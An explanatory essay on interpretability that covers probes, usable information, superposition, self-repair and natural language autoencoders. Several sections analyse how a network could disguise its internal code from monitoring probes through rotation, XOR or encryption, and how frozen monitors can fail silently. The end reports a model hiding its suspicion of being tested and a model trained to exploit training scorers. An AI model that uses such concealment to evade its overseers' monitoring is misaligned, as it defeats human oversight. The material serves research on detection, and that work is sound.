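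The direction that adds a feature can also differ from the direction that detects it. In the sheared network, adding (1, 0) to the hidden activation raises the first output and leaves the second alone. But reading the first output from the hidden layer requires a probe with weights (1, −9), which point about 84 degrees away from (1, 0). Yao and colleagues stress that the two directions are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Converting one into the other requires an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines which directions count as perpendicular.

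Park and colleagues choose this rule according to meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of any two such concepts perpendicular. If knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word reveals almost nothing about the other's, then a suitable rule is

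⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀC⁻¹w

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of U, which records how they vary together across the vocabulary.

This rule undoes the effect of A because multiplying v and w by A also changes C into ACAᵀ, so the factors of A cancel. For example, suppose v = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and C is the identity, so ⟨v, w⟩ = 0. The shear leaves v unchanged but turns w into (9, 1) and C into [[82, 9], [9, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −9], [−9, 82]]. The new product is 1 × 9 − 9 × 1 = 0, although the ordinary cosine has risen from 0 to 0.994.

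In tests on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, such as male to female and French to Spanish, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under this rule, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts. For every concept except thing to part, word pairs that differed in the concept pointed in a common direction more than random word pairs did. Park and colleagues used the rule to convert directions that detect a concept into directions that change it. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

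Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular doesn't give a unique rule, because it leaves d free numbers that Park and colleagues have no principled way to choose. They also studied only the final layer. A real transformer may have less freedom than their argument allows, because RMSNorm gives all final activations the same length once its learned scales have moved into U. If the activations cover enough directions, any matrix A that preserves that length must be a rotation. The architecture can therefore fix the angles, though this doesn't make them meaningful.

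### The price of a disguise

A network, or someone editing its weights, could disguise the network's internal code by rotating it. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights or the sensitivity to weight noise. But it also preserves the similarities between the network's representations of different inputs.

Disguising these similarities requires larger weights, though not as large as the shear suggests. In the copying network, giving the two hidden activations a cosine of c requires a sum of squared weights of at least 4/√(1 − c²), a minimum reached when both activations are equally long. The sum was originally 4, and it rises to about 9 for a cosine of 0.9, 36 for 0.994, and 283 for 0.9999. A strong disguise is therefore practical, but an almost perfect one makes the network fragile. Penalizing large weights during training would work against the disguise, as would storing the weights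 with fewer bits, because rounding acts much like weight noise.

In a transformer, the surrounding weights can cancel few such changes to the residual stream or the MLP neurons, but they can cancel more changes to the values that attention heads copy between tokens. All of these changes are linear, and a suitable inner product or a refitted probe can undo several of them.

A nonlinear disguise at the final layer needs either directions that the output matrix ignores or a small change in the output. The change can be so small that it barely affects the usual training loss. Earlier layers have more freedom because later layers can undo a nonlinear code, but no theorem yet gives a useful limit on how much a large language model could disguise its internals this way.

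## What it means for internals to be unreadable

Whether a network's internals are readable depends on the reader and the resources they have, such as labelled examples, computing time, the network's weights or an older copy of the network. For example, a rotation can defeat a linear probe fitted before it, but not one refitted afterwards.

"Readable" can also mean several things:

- Information is *present* in an activation if some function of the activation predicts the property, however long it would take to find or compute that function.
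- Information is *usable* by a class of readers if some reader in that class can predict the property.
- Information is available *without labels* if a reader can extract it even though nobody has supplied examples from this network with known answers.
- A *mechanism* is understood if a person can explain which weights and units compute the property, and how.

An activation can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A photograph's pixels contain all the information that ResNet-50 later extracts from them, but Alain and Bengio's linear probe could recover almost none of it from the pixels directly. Even when a probe has a perfect AUC, the network's mechanism remains unexplained.

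### Usable information

In Shannon's information theory, two variables share information if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, however much computation this takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

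Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class V of readers. A reader f looks at an activation x and assigns a probability to each possible value of the property. If it gives the true value y the probability f\[x\](y), it pays a cost of −log₂ f\[x\](y) bits, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for a probability of 50%. Now let

- H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average cost that readers in V can reach when they see the activation
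- H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest average cost they can reach without seeing it

The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If a yes-or-no property is true half the time, a reader without the activation can do no better than assign it a probability of 50% every time, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the true answer a probability of 90%, its log loss is about 0.15 bits, so the activation holds about 0.85 bits of information about the property that linear probes can use.

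If V contains every possible function, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a number, and error is measured as squared error, it gives the variance of that number times R², the fraction of the variance that a linear regression explains. The definition also requires that readers be able to ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative.

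Processing data can never add Shannon information, but it can add usable information, as decrypting a message or passing an image through the layers of a classifier does. Conversely, changing how a network encodes information internally can remove usable information while preserving all the Shannon information.

Usable information is also much easier to measure than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from n examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with a larger constant for richer classes of readers. Researchers can therefore show that a given class of readers fails on an activation, but they can rarely show that the information is gone.

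### Refitting a linear probe

No invertible linear change can reduce what linear probes can use. Suppose the original activation is h and the changed one is h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A probe on the original computes w · h + b. On the changed network, keep b and use the weights

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The new score is

w′ · h′ + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = w · h + b

which is the old score for every input. The argument also works in reverse, since any probe w′ on the changed network matches the probe w = Aᵀw′ on the original. Linear probes can therefore compute exactly the same set of scores on both networks, so the best accuracy, the best AUC and the usable information are all the same. In the sheared copying network, for instance, this formula turns the probe (1, 0) into (1, −9).

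Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show which other kinds of probe have this property. They prove that, among families of continuous functions with a limited number of adjustable coefficients, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree survive every invertible linear change and shift. Linear probes are degree 1, and quadratic probes, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, are degree 2. When Lee and Kondor applied 20 random changes to a 64-dimensional test problem, a quadratic probe converted by formula reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the original axes had an R² of −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

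The proposition concerns the best possible probe. Real probes are trained on limited data, and researchers usually penalize the weights to stop a probe from fitting noise. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Rotation turns w into Rw, which has the same length, so the penalty doesn't change. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that rotating the training and test data together leaves the predictions of logistic regression with an L2 penalty unchanged. A shear can change the penalty. The probe (1, 0) has a squared length of 1 and its counterpart (1, −9) has 82, so a strong penalty could prevent the refitted probe from reaching the old score. *Whitening* the activations first, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, solves this because the whitened versions of h and h′ differ only by a rotation.

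An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of a probe's weights, and rotating the coordinates can change that sum. A probe that reads a single coordinate with weight 1 has an L1 penalty of 1. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the same probe needs thousands of small weights whose absolute values add up to about 51. Researchers use L1 penalties to pick out a few useful coordinates, but after a rotation the useful information may no longer be concentrated in a few coordinates.

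This can mean the reader needs more labelled examples. Ng tested logistic regression with 100 examples on data with up to 1,000 coordinates, only one of which mattered. As the number of coordinates grew, the error stayed very low with an L1 penalty but quickly rose towards 50%, the rate for random guessing, with an L2 penalty. Ng also proved that for any method that treats all rotated versions of a problem alike, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant coordinates. With an L1 penalty, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. So rotating a network could increase the number of examples needed to fit a probe, even though the best possible probe performs just as well. The effect is probably modest in a transformer's residual stream, where single native coordinates track properties only slightly better than random directions do.

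### What a frozen probe loses

A frozen probe keeps its old weights w when the network changes. If a rotation R turns the activations h into Rh, the probe computes w · Rh = (Rᵀw) · h, so it measures the original activations along Rᵀw instead of w. If the property shows up only as a difference along w, the difference in the probe's scores is multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Rᵀw.

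At 30 degrees the factor is 0.87. Suppose the positive examples originally scored 3 on average and the negative examples 0, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, but a monitor with its threshold at 2 now catches about 73% of the positive examples instead of 84%. The false alarm rate stays the same, so tracking it would not reveal the drop.

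A random rotation does much more damage, because it leaves the old and new directions nearly perpendicular. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle between two random directions approximately follows a Gaussian centred on 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d radians in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.9 degrees. The average size of the cosine is

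√(2/(πd)) ≈ 0.012

and its sign is as likely to be negative as positive. In the example, the average scores of the two groups would then typically differ by less than 0.04, and the AUC would be within about 0.01 of guessing.

So a frozen probe can become useless without any loss of usable information. Its failure is evidence that the encoding has changed. How much the encoding changes when developers update real models is an empirical question.

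### Four grades of concealment

It helps to grade concealment by the strongest reader it defeats:

- Concealment from a *frozen reader* defeats a probe that nobody has updated since the network changed.
- Concealment from a *refitted linear reader* defeats every linear probe, including the best one that new labelled examples could produce.
- Concealment from a *refitted nonlinear reader* also defeats more flexible readers, such as quadratic probes and small neural networks.
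- Concealment from *every efficient reader* defeats any procedure that could run in a practical amount of time.

Each class of readers includes the ones before it, so a code that no quadratic probe can read is also one that no linear probe can read. Three codes show how much the grades differ.

| How the network stores the property | Frozen probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear reader | Best efficient reader |
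|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated at random | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| As an XOR of two numbers | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Encrypted, with the key out of reach | fails | fails | fails | fails if the cipher is secure |

In the XOR code, the activation contains two numbers a and b, each either 1 or −1. They are equal if the property is true and different if it is false. Whether or not the property is true, each number is 1 half the time. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c. Its scores for the two "true" pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie equally far above and below c, as do its scores for the two "false" pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The AUC is therefore exactly 0.5 whatever the weights are, and linear probes have no usable information. A quadratic probe can use the full bit because it can compute the product ab, which is 1 when the property is true and −1 when it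 is false. Lee and Kondor tested this by embedding such pairs in 64 dimensions with a random linear map and shift. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.501 and the quadratic probe's was 1.000.

A network could use an XOR code cheaply, since two ReLU neurons are enough to decode it. The sum

max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b)

is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ. But this sum is a linear probe on those two neurons. If a network decodes the property like this in order to act on it, a researcher who fits linear probes to the neurons as well as to the stream will find it there.

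Nonlinear probes vary greatly in how many weights they need. If a property depended on the product of N such numbers instead of two, a polynomial probe would need degree N. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a general quadratic probe has about 8.4 million weights and a cubic one about 11.5 billion, far more than most labelled datasets could determine. A probe that only multiplies two weighted sums can read the two-number code with just 8,192 weights. A researcher who guesses the form of the code can therefore read it with much less data.

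Some ordinary properties have this form even when nothing is being hidden. For example, a subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor fitted 30 linear probes to the subject and the verb in three Pythia models, then compared ways of combining the scores to detect agreement. A weighted sum reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, while a method based on one product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. There was a similar but smaller gain, from 0.906 to 0.976, in detecting when a model had either helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that training has taught a network to hide something.

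An encrypted value is different in kind. Xu and colleagues discuss RSA, a cipher with which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can practically decrypt it. An RSA-encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the original, but almost none that a reader without the key can practically use. If a message is instead combined with a random key of the same length that is used only once, the encrypted text alone contains no information about the message. The same would be true of the XOR code if the activation contained a but not b.

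*Vector databases*, which store texts as embeddings, provide a direct comparison between rotation and encryption. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), researchers took 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but not erased, and tried to rebuild the original texts with Vec2Text, a network trained for this purpose. They scored the overlap between the rebuilt and original texts:

| Treatment of the embeddings | Overlap score |
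|---|---|
| none | 0.207 |
| random rotation | 0.073 |
| random rotation, then its inverse | 0.215 |
| AES encryption, key destroyed | 0.000 |

The rotation badly degraded Vec2Text's performance because Vec2Text was frozen and could not adapt to it. But the server has to keep the rotation matrix to use the embeddings, and anyone who obtains the matrix can reverse the rotation. A network that encrypted its own internal values would face a similar problem, because it would need some way to use them and its weights can be inspected. Whether it could overcome this problem depends on cryptographic hardness.

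### Reading without labels

Refitting a probe takes labelled examples from the changed network, which can be hard to get. To label examples for a deception probe, someone would need to know when the changed network was being deceptive. Researchers can sometimes avoid refitting by translating the changed network's activations into the representation used by an older network, whose probes still work.

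A reader who can run both networks on the same inputs can easily find the translation between them. Each input gives a pair of activations, h and h′, and with as many independent pairs as dimensions the reader can solve h′ = Ah for A. Two different models won't match exactly, but an approximate translation can still be useful. Lee and Kondor trained probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and used unlabelled pairs to move them to Mistral-7B, a model from another company. The AUC on Mistral ranged from 0.67 for attempts to bypass safety training to 0.97 for positive or negative sentiment.

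Translation is possible even without pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a text into a single vector. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors but can't run the model that produced them and has never seen the texts. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate the stolen vectors into the space of a model that the attacker can run. The training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from real vectors in that space, that return to the original vectors when translated back, and that preserve the dot products between vectors.

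They trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million texts and the other model's vectors for a million different texts. They then translated held-out vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the vector for the same text. Among five text models, the nearest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. For some pairs, existing tools could extract some information from the translated vectors about as many as 80% of a set of company emails.

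Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar results with a nearly orthogonal matrix, about 26,000 texts per model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method shows why pairs aren't necessary:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters of similar texts.
2. Compute the similarity between every two clusters of the same model.
3. Match the clusters of one model to those of the other so that the similarities agree as well as possible.
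4. Describe every vector by its similarity to each cluster centre, and use this to find approximate partners in the other model.
5. Compute the rotation that best maps vectors onto their partners, then improve the partners and the rotation in turn.

Dar repeated the clustering and matching 30 times and combined the results to reduce errors. The nearest candidate was correct in 96% to 100% of cases. Suppose one model has a cluster about tennis that is close to a cluster about football and far from one about tax law. Rotating the vectors moves all three clusters but doesn't change how similar they are to each other, so the pattern of similarities can be used to identify each cluster.

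These methods could probably undo other linear disguises. A shear changes the similarities, but whitening both sets of activations leaves only a rotation to find. Finding it requires a distinctive pattern in the activations. If the whitened activations followed a perfect Gaussian, they would look the same from every direction, and no method could recover the rotation without matched pairs of activations. A nonlinear disguise could also destroy the pattern.

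*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses an unknown rotation to hide a user's words from the server that runs the transformer. The server computes in rotated coordinates, so it can't recognize the words by comparing activations with the public table of embeddings. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might still recover the rotation first, which is the problem Dar's method solves for text embeddings.

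Translation without pairs is less dependable than the best results suggest. Vec2vec's accuracy on medical records fell to between 1% and 60% for models built on different base networks. Its training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, which an attacker without known pairs would find hard to identify. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) instead reported average results, measuring the fraction of candidates that were closer than the correct one. Random matching gives 0.5. On ten pairs of text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41, Dar's method 0.0003 and the paper's own method 0.0000.

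Schnaus and colleagues mainly wanted to match images with captions, using image models and language models trained separately. Their average score on this task was 0.154, which is enough to match a picture of a kitchen with captions about kitchens, but rarely with its own caption. Matches were better when the two models' geometry was more similar. But the standard ways to measure that similarity need image-caption pairs, so nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether a translation will work.

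The text-model results are probably a better guide to what would happen with a disguised network, since the original and disguised versions share all their knowledge. But all these methods depend on labels collected for the older network. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, although a person still has to work out what each of its dictionary entries means. It also works after a rotation, because it penalizes the activity of those entries, and that activity stays the same when the dictionary is rotated along with the network's activations.

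### When a probe finds too much

A probe's success also doesn't always show that the network computed a property, because a powerful probe might be computing the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

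Hewitt and Liang measured this danger with *control tasks*. They fitted probes to ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict the part of speech of each word from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language can help with this task, so the probe has to memorize the tags. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

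| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task alone, the three probes look equally good. The control task shows that the large neural network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, is a popular way to limit what the probe learns, but it didn't reliably help.

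Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

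Accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74% on a control task, even though other evidence suggested that the method added little knowledge of its own. The paper questions whether random labels isolate what the probe contributes. An activation that clearly identifies each word makes random tags easier to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, possibly because word identity was easier to read in the first layer.

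Control tasks also can't show whether the network uses what a selective probe finds. To test this, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped one sport for another. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a probe can be accurate even when structure it ignores controls the network's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

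How much this matters depends on the purpose. A monitor that detects requests for help with cyberattacks is useful even if the probe does some of the computation. A claim that the network itself represents its answer as false needs stronger evidence. The more powerful the probe, the weaker the evidence its success provides about the network.

### What rotation does to circuits

Circuit analysis aims at the mechanism, and much of it needs no refitting after a rotation. As with induction heads, the direct connection between two MLP layers is a product of weights in which the rotation cancels. If W_out writes to the stream, W_in reads from it, and A is any invertible change of axes, then

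(W_inA⁻¹)(AW_out) = W_inW_out

A researcher can compute this product without labels, inputs or knowledge of A.

Rotating the stream also leaves the tokens and neurons at the ends of these connections unchanged. Once the learned normalization scales are folded into the neighbouring matrices, W_inE gives the direct effect of each input token on each neuron, and UW_out gives the direct effect of each neuron on each output token. Tokens and neurons both have privileged axes, so a researcher can follow a path from token to neuron to token without interpreting the stream's coordinates. If someone has reordered the neurons, the researcher can still identify them by their connections.

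Knowing the exact connections is still far from understanding the mechanism. With 16,384 neurons per layer, the product for one pair of layers has about 268 million entries, and it omits attention and the effects of the nonlinearity. But weights can reveal what a probe on the stream misses. For the XOR code, they would show two neurons that both read a and b, with opposite signs, and pass their sum to later layers.

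## Spreading a feature over many units

A network can learn from the start to represent one property through small changes in many units, even though it can't use an exact symmetry to blend its neurons. Someone who inspected the units one at a time might then fail to find the property.

### Distributed codes, superposition and polysemantic units

A code is *distributed* if a single feature changes the values of many units. It uses *superposition* if there are more features than dimensions. A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. These properties often occur together, but examples with two features, A and B, show that they are different:

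| Direction of A | Direction of B | Distributed | Superposition | Polysemantic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | no | no | no |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | yes | no | yes |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | yes | no | no |
| 1 | −1 | no | yes | yes |

If features outnumber units, at least one unit has to respond to two of them, so superposition always produces polysemantic units. A rotation can produce them too, as in the second row, so finding polysemantic units doesn't prove there is superposition.

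*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) splits the traditional idea of a distributed representation into superposition and composition. In composition, a network represents a thing by combining its properties. For example, it could represent a red square by using one unit for "red" and another for "square". This doesn't require features to overlap.

### Why rare features make superposition worthwhile

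In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

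Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is *interference*, the error when activity in one feature is partly read as activity in another. In this linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total error. A ReLU changes this because it sets negative values to zero. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference it causes in the others, and a negative bias b can also remove small positive interference.

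The last row of the table shows how this works. Suppose A and B are equally important and share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only A is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and the network recovers (1, 0) exactly. If only B is active, h = −1 and it recovers (0, 1). If both equal 1, they cancel, and the network recovers neither.

Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The expected error from sharing is p²/3. If the network uses the whole dimension for A and always outputs B's average value, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. With p = 0.05, the error is about 0.0008 from sharing and about 0.016 from ignoring B, which is 19 times as large. If both features are always active, the error from sharing is four times as large as the error from ignoring B.

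Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence on sparsity when they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Larger spaces have far more room. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the practical limit is interference, which builds up as features are added. Suppose N features have random directions in d dimensions, and each is active with probability p and strength 1. A reader looking along one feature's direction then picks up interference from the others of typical size

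√(Np/d)

With 1,024 dimensions and 100,000 features, each active on one input in 2,000, about 50 features are active at a time and the interference is about 0.22. Doubling the number of features raises it to 0.31. If each of the 100,000 features were active on 1% of inputs, the interference would be 0.99, about as large as the feature the reader is looking for. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions only if most of them are rare.

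Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. If most neurons in modern language models have one main function, as Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argue, superposition may be less common among neurons than in the crowded residual stream.

### What a linear probe recovers

If a feature of size 1 is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, each coordinate gets 1/√1,024, or about 0.031. If each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its *signal-to-noise ratio* (its signal divided by the standard deviation of its noise) is about 0.31. Using that coordinate alone to detect the feature gives an AUC of only about 0.59.

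A linear probe along the feature's direction multiplies each coordinate by 0.031 and adds up the results. The signal is 1,024 × 0.031², or about 1. The noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation stays at 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 10, which gives an AUC of almost exactly 1.

The reader doesn't need to know the direction in advance and can estimate it simply, by subtracting the average activation on examples without the feature from the average on examples with it. With 100 examples of each kind, the estimated direction would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9, and with 10 of each, nearly 6. Spreading therefore hides a feature from someone who inspects units one at a time, but not from a refitted linear probe.

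Real noise isn't independent, and much of it comes from other features. Adding the interference of 0.22 from the previous example lowers the ratio from 10 to about 4, which still gives an AUC of 0.998. Noise concentrated along the feature's own direction would do more harm, because summing over more coordinates wouldn't cancel it. Real features may also be less evenly spread than in this example, since de Varda and colleagues found that probe weights were more concentrated in a language model's native axes than in random ones.

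### Spreading over tokens and layers

Most probes read one token at one layer, so a network could also make a feature harder to detect by spreading it over many tokens. Suppose 100 tokens each carry a piece of size 0.1 along the same direction. A probe on one token has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, but averaging its scores over all 100 tokens brings the ratio back to 10.

This fails if each token uses a different direction. The reader then has to fit weights for all the tokens together, 102,400 instead of 1,024, and needs many more labelled examples. But for the network to use the feature in choosing its next word, attention heads have to bring the relevant information into the current token's stream, where a probe might find it.

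Spreading a feature over several layers raises a different difficulty, because later layers may partly cancel what an earlier one writes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. The effect was absent early in training and grew as training continued.

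Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a probe or sparse autoencoder at a single layer might detect a feature that the next layer will remove. The measurements are stronger evidence that the cancellation happens than that this explanation is correct.

A network could also store the feature nonlinearly, as in the XOR code, but this makes the feature harder for the network itself to use. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a nonlinear code takes more layers to decode. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suspect that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient.

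### When other components compensate

Circuit analysis is also harder when several components can support the same behaviour. Researchers often test a component by *ablation*, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output or its output for an unrelated input. Later components sometimes make up for the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. The model's answer may then hardly change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter.

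In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token, then ablated the layer and measured how far the score fell. For most layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removed that contribution and could also disrupt later layers.

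Removing one attention layer had two effects that partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together offset about 70% of the loss.

The MLP effect can occur without a backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

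In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair across several model families when they removed single attention heads as the models processed ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Normalization alone could make up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the stream vector, so the final normalization divides it by a smaller number and enlarges everything left. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. If normalization enlarges the rest by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the network into a state it would never normally reach.

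Two papers from 2026 explain compensation in different ways. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for dormant backups. It uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for this completion, and the model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

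Testing components by removing them one at a time can miss such backups. If a later step takes the larger of two components' outputs, and both outputs are 1, removing either component alone changes nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters. Ranking the heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

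Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons gradually and measured how much other components supported the correct answer. Over the normal range of activity, this support was close to a straight line:

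E(λ) = o + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons behave normally, 0 when they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 when they indicate the opposite answer. The constant o is the component's support when λ = 0. A component with a negative slope γ opposes the main neurons. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If a component switched on only after a failure, its support would stay flat and then rise.

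The two explanations can overlap. If o = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, a component contributes nothing when the main neurons are intact and 0.5 when their signal is gone, so it looks dormant even though the way it responds never changes. Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied one simple task and chose components already linked to words for truth and falsehood, so they haven't shown that every backup works this way.

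In either case, ablation can make a main component look unimportant and lead researchers to leave its backups out of the circuit. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does limited damage to circuit analysis, because researchers mainly need to know which components matter, and ablating a component can still have a clear effect when the repair is only partial. The danger is greater if someone removes a circuit to stop a behaviour, since the backups may keep the behaviour going. Self-repair doesn't hide the information from a probe, though.

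### Natural language autoencoders

Linear probes can find a spread-out feature if someone knows what to look for and has labelled examples. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which turn an activation into words and back, need neither. They take the whole activation as input, so spreading a feature over coordinates doesn't by itself stop them from describing it. An NLA uses two copies of the language model. The *verbalizer* takes an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from z.

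Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. They first train the verbalizer to imitate another model's summaries of text, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. After this step, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After full training, they explained 60–80%.

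The two copies could develop a private code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

NLA descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned the suspicion. Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known faults in the systems that score a model's answers during training. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

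The descriptions are still incomplete and often wrong in detail. A description that captures 80% of the variance can still miss an important feature, because some important features account for very little variance. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, changed which sport a model named by swapping a small component. An NLA also reads only one activation from one layer, so its description can depend on the layer. In the Haiku experiment, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring systems, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

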